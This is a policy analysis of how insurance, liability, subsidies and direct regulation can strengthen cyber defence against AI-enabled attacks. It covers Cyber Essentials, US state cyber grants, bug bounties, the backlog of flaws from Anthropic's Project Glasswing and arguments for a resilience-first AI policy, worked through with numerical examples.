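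Two of the recommendations address specific failures of cyber insurance. Insurers would share incident data, and they could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A hacked company's lawyer would then find it harder to keep the cause of the attack out of writing, although the report might still help someone sue the company.

The plan does much less for cases where a criminal uses the model. It mainly concerns businesses that build or use AI agents, and it advises insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as the failure of a major model provider. It also depends on the law making somebody liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warns that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of their risks unless they are legally liable, because a company that owes victims nothing has little to insure.

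Audits have a further weakness if the developer chooses the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Connecticut is about to test the approach in a pilot that lets up to five approved organisations certify AI companies. Certification would help those companies in court without fully protecting them. The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous developer. But a policy with a low limit or a broad AI exclusion would bring back the same problem, because the insurer would pay little or nothing for the harm.

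## Subsidies for cyber defence

Subsidies can pay for protection that insurance and liability leave out, including repairs to shared software and security for organisations that cannot afford it. How much they improve defence depends on how many recipients would have protected themselves anyway. Official reviews of the main British and American schemes did not measure whether attacks fell. AI has also changed where subsidies do the most good, because software flaws have become easy to find but fixing them still depends on a small number of people.

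### What markets leave out

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using. Weil argues that liability alone cannot solve public-good problems, but that prizes and other subsidies might. He was writing about AI safety research, but the argument also applies to open-source software, because anyone may read, use and change its code.

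Suppose a flaw in an open-source program exposes 10,000 firms to an expected loss of USD 20 each, and a repair costs USD 50,000. The repair would save the firms an expected USD 200,000 in total, but no single firm would pay more than USD 20 for it, and each can wait for another to act. Liability does not help much, because the developers are often volunteers with little money. Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, who check changes and release new versions, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

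A firm that explains how criminals broke into its systems helps other firms, but risks lawsuits and embarrassment. Pain and Romanosky note that insurers hold data on incidents and losses across many industries, while governments often have classified intelligence on new methods of attack. Firms would get earlier warnings if insurers and governments shared this information, but an insurer that publishes its claims data also helps its competitors.

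A poor organisation cannot pay for its own protection, and other people suffer when its defences fail. If criminals shut down a small town's water utility, the residents lose their supply and cannot switch to a safer supplier. This protection is not a public good, however, since monitoring software guards only the organisation that runs it.

### Additionality

The share of subsidised purchases that would not have happened anyway is called additionality. Suppose a government pays USD 2,000 towards a security control at each of 100 firms, and 60 of them would have bought it regardless. The government spends USD 200,000 and gets 40 extra adoptions, so each one costs USD 5,000. In general:

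cost per extra adoption = subsidy per firm / additionality

Subsidies to firms that would have bought the service anyway are a transfer from taxpayers, not a loss to the economy as a whole. But taxes discourage some work and investment, so paying many such firms can still cancel the benefit of a scheme. Suppose that 60 of 100 payroll bureaus would buy monitoring anyway because a client insists on it. The other 40 are like the bureau in the earlier example, which needs a subsidy of a little over USD 750 to buy a USD 2,000 service that prevents USD 2,500 of losses a year. If the government pays all 100 bureaus USD 800, it spends USD 80,000. Society gains USD 500 from each of the 40 extra purchases, or USD 20,000 in total. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the scheme also costs the economy USD 20,000, so there is no net gain.

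AI-enabled attacks may lower additionality, because a greater risk can make monitoring worth its full price to the bureau. If the bureau had not noticed the greater risk, it would still decline, and a warning might achieve as much as a grant.

A government can raise additionality by paying only firms that lack the security control, but firms then gain by waiting for the subsidy, and careful firms help pay for careless competitors. Limiting the money to organisations that clearly cannot afford protection, such as small charities, avoids part of this problem.

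### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware and prompt updates. An organisation pays a fee and completes an online assessment that its board signs. The stricter Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

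Small firms also get some insurance with the certificate. Knowall's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026), a blog post by an IT support company, gives the cover as £25,000 for businesses with turnover under £20 million. That would help a firm through the first days of an attack but would pay only a small part of the payroll bureau's USD 250,000 loss. The government has also funded free places on the scheme, with hands-on help, for some small charities and legal-aid firms.

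The Cyber Essentials scheme remains small. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the science ministry DSIT, counted 31,294 certified organisations in the year to February 2024. That is less than 1% of the more than 5 million organisations that The Record says are eligible. About 31% of large private businesses had a certificate, compared with 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 staff and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten. When asked their main reason for getting certified, 35% of users said a government contract required it, which was the most common answer. Contract requirements therefore seem to drive certification more than financial help does, and they do not reach firms that never bid for government contracts.

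Ministers most often cite a figure based on insurance claims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. In 2024 the cybersecurity minister put the gap at 92%.

Certified firms may have been safer to begin with. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones 4%, and that 80% of certified firms are careful compared with 40% of the rest. Certified firms would then make 43% fewer claims (a rate of 1.6% compared with 2.8%) even if certification prevented nothing. Reproducing the full 80% gap in claims this way takes far more extreme assumptions, such as careless firms being ten times as likely to claim and 90% of certified firms but only 10% of the others being careful. Selection probably explains part of the gap, and the controls probably explain much of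 the rest.

Even so, the controls count as an effect of the certificate only if firms would not have adopted them without it. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, which would mean that the certificate had little effect on adoption. Some probably overestimated this likelihood, because interviewees also said that certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. Organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their security as those with one, although nearly three quarters of those without one followed no security standard.

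Pye Tait Consulting did not try to count attacks prevented, because successful attacks are rare and victims often do not disclose them. The certified and uncertified organisations it surveyed were also poorly matched for a test of cause and effect. The certified organisations received the survey through the companies that had certified them, while only 6% of the uncertified organisations that interviewers telephoned took part. Comparing the two groups also does not show what the free places achieved.

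The government could test whether free places improve security by allocating them by lottery when too many organisations apply. If a place halved a 1% yearly chance of a claim, the trial would need about 4,700 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial could be much smaller if it measured who had working controls a year later. If free places raised the share with multifactor login on every account from 40% to 60%, about 100 organisations in each group would be enough.

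### Help for small firms in Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore pay part of the cost of cyber defence for small firms. A Japanese programme approves low-cost packages of monitoring, emergency help and simple insurance, and a government subsidy has covered as much as half the fee for up to two years. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has offered to pay up to 70% of the cost of consultants who act as a small firm's part-time head of security.

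The Japanese design would suit the payroll bureau, which has nobody to read alerts. It would also pay half of a USD 2,000 fee, which is more than the USD 750 the bureau needs. But the bureau would have the same reason to refuse the service in the third year as in the first, so the improvement might end with the subsidy. Singapore's consultants leave behind a security plan, which lasts longer but protects the firm only if somebody carries it out. Neither government appears to have published a comparison of attacks on subsidised firms and similar unsubsidised ones, so the effect on losses is unknown.

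### American grants to states and towns

The US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program funds public bodies rather than firms. Congress authorised USD 1 billion for it over fiscal years 2022 to 2025. States must pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, and a quarter of that share must reach rural areas.

The rules guarantee each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico at least 1% of each year's funds, and four smaller territories get 0.25% each. At least 53% of the money therefore goes out regardless of how exposed a state is or how little it can afford. However, the law required the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to study a formula based on risk.

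The most detailed official audit is *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By August 2024 the government had provided about USD 172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects, an average of about USD 205,000 per project. The projects included writing security policies, hiring contractors, replacing equipment and setting up multifactor login. This was less than a third of the USD 600 million that Congress had authorised for the first two years, partly because officials held back awards until applicants supplied project details.

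GAO found that federal agencies followed the law when they reviewed applications and that seven selected applicants were eligible. The audit therefore shows that the money reached its intended recipients, but GAO did not examine whether the projects made any system harder to break into.

GAO's interviews provide weak evidence that the programme paid for work that would not otherwise have happened. Officials from three states stressed that Congress needed to renew the programme, which suggests some projects depended on it. Officials elsewhere planned to continue the work with other federal grants or their own money, so some of it might have gone ahead without the programme.

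The government already collects some data that could show more about the grants' effects. Grant recipients have to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, an annual self-assessment of gaps in their defences. Comparing changes in their scores with those of similar local governments without a grant would be a reasonable first measure. But the scores are self-reported, and the review is anonymous, which would make it difficult to match answers to grants.

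Older grants are even harder to assess. GAO's *Federal Grants* identified 27 programmes that state and local governments could use for cybersecurity, none of them designed for it. Agencies tracked cybersecurity spending in only ten of these programmes, where it totalled about USD 827 million between 2019 and 2022.

### Paying people to find flaws

Many large technology companies run bug bounties, which reward outside researchers who report security flaws privately. Bounties cost little when nobody finds anything, so they are a cheap way to use the skills of people a company could never hire. Pain and Romanosky suggest that insurers could put part of their premiums into bounties.

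An insurer acting alone would have little reason to fund bounties. If it had a tenth of the market and spent USD 1 million on bounties that cut the whole industry's claims by USD 5 million, its own claims would fall by only USD 500,000. A joint fund would solve this. One per cent of the world's cyber premiums, about USD 160 million a year, would pay for a large programme, although uninsured firms would benefit without contributing.

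A bounty also creates work, because someone has to check each report:

cost per real flaw = reward + (cost of checking a report / share of reports that are real)

If the reward is USD 500, checking a report costs USD 200 and half of the reports are real, each real flaw costs USD 900 before any repairs. If AI tools bring in many more reports and only one in ten is real, that cost rises to USD 2,500.

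In a test described in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic now scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers ask. Since AI developers do this at their own expense, government funding for more scanning might add little.

### Project Glasswing

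Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. At the project's launch in April 2026, it pledged USD 100 million in credits for its models and USD 4 million in donations for open-source security, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The credits can help find and fix vulnerabilities, but they do not pay maintainers' salaries.

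A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows what had happened to the flaws in open-source software by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. Its outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Anthropic sent them another 3,225 reports without this review, sometimes because maintainers asked for everything.

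Anthropic also keeps a ledger that lists the status of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. The dashboard's total of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026). On either count, maintainers had fixed at most about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

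These figures reach the public mainly through a critic, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on software flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he points out that the ledger gained 15 fixes in two months while findings rose by 11,813. The dashboard is less bleak. It listed 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so maintainers had patched about 200 more by November. Even at 100 a month, they would need more than three years to work through the remaining reports, though some of these will turn out not to be real flaws.

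Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the ledger's 1,654 duplicates don't support Garrity's further claim that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. His September review gives better evidence, because maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Criminals with similar tools could find unreported flaws too.

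### Why repairs are the shortage

Suppose an open-source project has 200 known flaws and one maintainer, who can fix 40 a year. A free scan that finds another 100 flaws would not increase the number of repairs. A second maintainer at USD 100,000 a year would double repairs to 80 a year, at a cost of USD 2,500 per extra repair. The scan would still help if it found flaws more dangerous than those already known, because the maintainer could fix them first.

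Poor judgements of severity reduce that benefit. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 25 of the reports that Anthropic sent him and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. His project now takes reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many.

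Organisations with paid engineers have kept up much better than volunteer projects. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that the software company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies chose to work with Anthropic, which selected the examples, but the contrast fits the view that volunteer projects fall behind for lack of staff time.

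Some funders now pay for more of the work between finding a flaw and repairing it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project checks each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Anthropic's free scanner sends proposed fixes with its reports, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). A maintainer still has to check that a proposed fix does not break anything else.

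Direct payments to open-source maintainers remain small. The Open Source Pledge, which asks companies for USD 2,000 a year for each developer they employ, has raised USD 7.2 million in about two years, according to RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026). Sentry, the software company that started the pledge, raised its yearly budget for maintainers from USD 750,000 to USD 1 million (Miricioiu, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, 2026). Some companies would pay but cannot find out whom to pay, because their programs contain unlisted compiled code from other projects. A public fund could choose projects by how many people depend on them, including projects that no company knows it uses.

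Payments to maintainers also need a test of additionality, since some maintainers would have fixed the same flaws unpaid. Dawn (2026), in *Funding Open Source Sustainability at CHAOSScon and FOSDEM*, reports that many corporate funders do not focus on measuring what their money achieves. Anthropic's ledger reveals the project and the dates once the period for keeping a flaw private has ended, so researchers could measure the effect of funding by comparing how long funded projects and similar unfunded ones took to patch reported flaws.

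## What a resilience-first AI policy would need from these tools

A resilience-first AI policy is based on the expectation that dangerous AI capabilities will spread, so it focuses mostly on withstanding their use. In cyber defence, such a policy would have to reach organisations with little protection today, including firms like the payroll bureau. Voluntary insurance cannot be its main tool, because it reaches only about one small firm in ten.

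### Where the idea comes from

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems exist and who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the harm that follows. It can make harmful use harder (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). The paper's examples of remedies for attacks on infrastructure include compensation schemes, backup power for hospitals and plans for rapid repair.

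Bernardi and colleagues wanted adaptation to complement restrictions on models, not replace them. They expected restrictions to weaken as training became cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated USD 4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fell, governments would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers.

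The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put resilience at the centre of AI policy and rejected nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on downloadable models. A society that relies on these limits has few other defences if someone steals or leaks a model. They accepted that nonproliferation would be more appealing if superintelligence were imminent, and that open models could then be dangerous.

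By 2026 governments and AI companies were using similar language. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine that Estonian officials helped to write, aims to make attacks "non-decisive" instead of trying to prevent them all. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI described a temporary "defender's window" and called for public and private investment in defence before attackers widely obtain the same capabilities. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such investment because it sells AI that defenders would use.

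### Restricting models or withstanding them

The best argument for restricting models is that a developer's filter, unlike insurance or grants, protects even firms that do nothing to defend themselves. But every firm loses that protection at once when an equally capable model becomes available without the filter. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

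A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use the time. At the recent rate of about 100 patches a month for flaws that Anthropic's models found, a three-month delay would allow about 300 repairs, but more than 4,000 reported flaws were still unpatched in November. A government that restricts models would therefore also need to pay for repairs.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe opposes restrictions, arguing that they would hurt defenders more than attackers because attackers will avoid hosted models, which developers monitor (Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*). But Anthropic has reported criminals using its hosted models, so some attackers do take the risk. Saxe also notes that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Large companies can use that advantage, but the payroll bureau has nobody to run the tools.

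Resilience can be slow to build. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Resilience also needs cooperation from many more people than restricting AI companies does. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that a president can impose restrictions largely alone, while resilience requires legislation, funding and coordination between agencies, which they think the US government does poorly.

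The choice between the two policies matters less for cyber defence than for AI policy in general. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because faster progress makes slowing down defenders more dangerous.

### Five needs and four tools

Automated attackers can target organisations that were once not worth a person's time, so a resilience-first policy has to protect most firms, as well as schools and hospitals. It has to improve defences within weeks, because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. It must also protect the software and cloud services that thousands of firms share. Because it is designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, it needs a plan for a very large incident and a way to compensate victims.

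The table compares how well each tool meets these needs. Direct rules are laws that require security measures or incident reports, whether or not anyone has suffered a loss.

| Need | Insurance | Liability | Subsidy | Direct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach most firms | Weak: about nine in ten small firms have no policy | Partial: the law applies widely, but victims recover little | Partial: grants can reach poor firms, but many never apply | Potentially strong: a law can bind every firm, though most exempt small ones |
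| Bring change within weeks | Partial: alerts are quick, but new terms wait for renewal | Weak: lawsuits take years | Partial: existing schemes can pay quickly, but new ones start slowly | Partial: regulators can use existing powers, but new laws take years |
| Protect shared systems | Weak: an insurer that pays for repairs also helps its rivals | Partial: it can move rich vendors, but not volunteers | Strong: public money can pay maintainers whom customers do not | Partial: rules can bind commercial suppliers, but cannot staff volunteer projects |
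| Survive a very large event | Partial: insurers can pay only up to their limits and capital | Weak: one defendant cannot compensate thousands of firms | Strong: a government can borrow after the event | Partial: rules can require backups, but do not pay for losses |
| Compensate victims | Strong for insured firms, but nothing for the rest | Weak: criminals rarely pay, and contracts protect vendors | Partial: the state can pay uninsured victims at taxpayers' expense | Weak: fines usually go to the state |

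### The coverage ceiling

Suppose a country has 100,000 small firms, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a serious incident each year, so it expects 1,000 incidents. If 10,000 of the firms have insurance and insurance halves their risk, they suffer 50 incidents instead of 100. The total falls to 950, a reduction of 5%. In general:

fall in total incidents = insured firms' share of incidents × fall among insured firms

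| Share of small firms with insurance | Insurance cuts their incidents by a quarter | Insurance halves their incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% |

Halving incidents is a generous assumption, since Marsh's study found no significant change in ransomware attacks after firms bought cover. On the other hand, riskier firms are more likely to buy insurance. If insured firms had twice the risk of the others, they would account for 18% of incidents, and halving their risk would reduce the total by 9%. Criminals who fail to break into insured firms could also turn to uninsured ones, which would reduce the benefit.

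If AI doubled the number of incidents to 2,000, insurance at today's take-up would reduce the total only to 1,900. Even if every firm had insurance that halved its risk, the total would fall only to the original 1,000.

Insurance is also slow to spread new requirements. If policies renew evenly through the year, only about 770 of the 10,000 insured firms, or less than 1% of all small firms, would face a new condition in its first four weeks.

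Cheaper policies would raise take-up by only a limited amount. In the Munich Re survey that Currat and colleagues cite, respondents' reasons for having no cover included not understanding the product (23%), thinking they had no cyber exposure (15%) and fearing the insurer's risk assessment (11%).

### Compulsory cover

Governments could raise the ceiling by requiring firms to buy cyber insurance. CSIS describes car insurance as a precedent. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. Compulsory car insurance mainly pays people whom the driver harms. The closest cyber equivalent would pay the payroll bureau's clients, but only if the law made the bureau liable for their losses.

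Making insurance compulsory would increase the number of policies more easily than it would improve security. The Institute for Security and Technology cites research finding that some small firms got cover after answering as few as four questions. Firms forced to buy a policy would look for insurers that ask this little. If compulsory cover reduced each firm's risk by only 10%, total incidents would fall by 10%, which is twice the reduction in the voluntary case but would require ten times as many policies.

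Compulsory insurance would also let insurers put a firm out of business by refusing to cover it. Requiring them to accept every firm would prevent this, but it would remove the threat of refusal, which seems to work better than discounts as an incentive. Currat and colleagues warn against forcing insurers to take on cyber risks they cannot assess and manage.

Compulsory cover would also make an event that hits many firms at once far more expensive for insurers. If a flaw in shared software hit one in ten of the 100,000 firms and each claim cost USD 240,000, insurers would owe USD 2.4 billion, compared with USD 240 million at today's take-up. At the bureau's premium of USD 3,400, USD 2.4 billion is about seven years of premiums from all 100,000 firms.

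Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of compulsory cyber insurance for ordinary firms. A government could try it first in one sector that holds other people's money or data, such as payroll services, and compare that sector's incidents with those of similar businesses.

### Requirements from customers and insurers

Private contracts can make insurance nearly compulsory without a law. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When the United States and its allies used sanctions in 2012 to cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it because few terminals accepted uninsured ships.

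Small firms have more ways to avoid a demanding customer. If contracts led three in ten uninsured small firms to buy cover, take-up would rise from 10% to 37%, and insurance that halved incidents at insured firms would reduce the total by 18.5%. Take-up would probably rise less, since government contracts have led few British firms to get a Cyber Essentials certificate. A customer that asks only for proof of insurance also gives its supplier a reason to buy the cheapest policy. A customer that cares about security can require multifactor login directly.

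Insurers could apply a minimum standard to every customer, but firms could then switch to a less demanding insurer. A regulator could prevent this by making all cyber insurers require the same few controls, but some firms would then drop insurance to avoid the controls. If a fifth of insured firms did so, take-up would fall from 10% to 8% and the most that insurance could achieve would fall from 5% to 4%.

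Fire safety offers a better model. According to CSIS, private bodies, including one that fire insurers founded in 1896, write the American fire and building codes. State and local governments then adopt the codes as law, so even uninsured buildings have to comply. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes. Cyber insurers could use their claims data to propose a short list of security controls, and governments could require them of firms that have never bought a policy.

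### What direct rules can do

A direct rule can reduce incidents more than voluntary insurance even if compliance is low. If a legal standard led one in five small firms to adopt controls that halved their risk, total incidents would fall by 10%. That is twice the reduction in the insurance example, though the rule would not reduce incidents further at firms that already had the controls.

Britain has so far relied mostly on persuading ordinary firms to improve their security. In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, called basic cyber hygiene "the absolute minimum we should expect of any serious organisation", according to Computer Weekly. But he only invited firms to sign a voluntary pledge to make security a board responsibility and meet the Cyber Essentials standard. The government also announced £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses. That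 would be less than £18 for each of the more than 5 million organisations eligible for Cyber Essentials. At £1,800 per firm, the money could help 50,000 of them, or about 1%.

Binding rules mostly cover larger or more critical organisations. A British bill to strengthen the 2018 rules on essential services was still before the House of Commons in May 2026, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff in sectors such as energy, transport and health. These organisations must manage their cyber risks, warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The payroll bureau, with 30 staff, would usually fall outside the directive.

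NIS2 shows how long direct rules can take. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. The directive has little force in countries where regulators have no national law to apply. The delay may help researchers, who could compare incidents at similar firms in countries that adopted the rules earlier and later.

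Compliance is also expensive. When the Commission proposed the directive in 2020, it estimated that newly covered organisations would have to spend up to 22% more on IT security in the first years. A company that spends €200,000 a year would pay up to €44,000 more. The rule would be worthwhile for society only if the extra spending prevented at least as much expected loss each year, including losses to customers and suppliers.

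Extending such rules to small firms would require many more inspections. Inspecting 1 million small firms once every ten years would take 1,000 inspectors if each visited 100 firms a year. Automated external scans would cost much less but reveal little about a firm's internal security.

### Mandatory incident reports

Reports of attacks help other firms only if somebody quickly turns them into warnings. Reporting also adds work for a firm in the middle of a crisis. For example, a European company that loses personal data may have to notify both its cybersecurity authority and its data protection authority about the same attack.

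Firms have reasons not to report cyber incidents. Suppose a report would cost a firm USD 100,000 in lawsuits and lost customers, and the fine for hiding the incident is USD 500,000. The firm gains from reporting only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. Protecting the contents of reports from use in lawsuits would lower that threshold.

Narrow definitions also leave out important incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that incidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the EU's AI law in light of its purpose. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the same break-in.

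The best evidence that such duties reduce harm comes from American breach notification laws. Kesari estimated that a duty to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. That is some reason to expect a benefit, but data thieves and ransomware gangs respond to different defences. Currat and colleagues add that better incident data could help insurers price cover more accurately but might also make it scarcer or more expensive. This could happen if the reports showed that insurers had been underestimating losses.

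### Combining private and public cover

Currat and colleagues describe a layered design in which security standards reduce ordinary losses, insurers and investors cover the losses they can measure, and a public-private partnership takes on losses beyond that. Governments would state in advance how much they were willing to pay.

Several countries already have part of such a system for terrorism. French property policies must include terrorism cover, and the state backs insurers with an unlimited guarantee. But the French, British and Spanish schemes cover only physical damage from cyberattacks. The German and Dutch schemes also cover non-physical damage, which would include more of the harm cyberattacks usually cause, but ordinary ransomware would probably not qualify as terrorism.

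A public layer that only supports private policies cannot cover more firms than those policies do. If a single event hit 10,000 small firms and 1,000 of them had insurance, the public money would help insurers pay those 1,000. If each firm lost USD 250,000, the other 9,000 would bear USD 2.25 billion in losses.

The government could instead promise to pay uninsured small firms directly after a very large event, provided they had met a security standard beforehand. Suppose such an event has a 2% chance each year and hits one firm in ten. A promise to pay USD 240,000 would then be worth USD 480 a year to the payroll bureau. That would probably persuade it to use multifactor login on every account, but not to buy monitoring, which would take added incentives totalling USD 750 a year. A yearly grant of just over USD 270 on top of the promise would close the gap.

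Private insurance would still cover ordinary break-ins under this design, so the bureau would still have a reason to buy a policy. Like any backstop with security conditions, it would work only if the government checked firms' controls beforehand. Cyber Essentials already combines a certificate with a small amount of insurance, so Britain could test the idea by adding the promise to the certificate and measuring how many more firms applied.

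A public layer might also prevent further economic damage after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe causing USD 100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this with the period after the September 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The size of the loss is speculative. But if a government had agreed its share beforehand, insurers would have a reason to keep selling policies, whereas negotiations after the event could take months.
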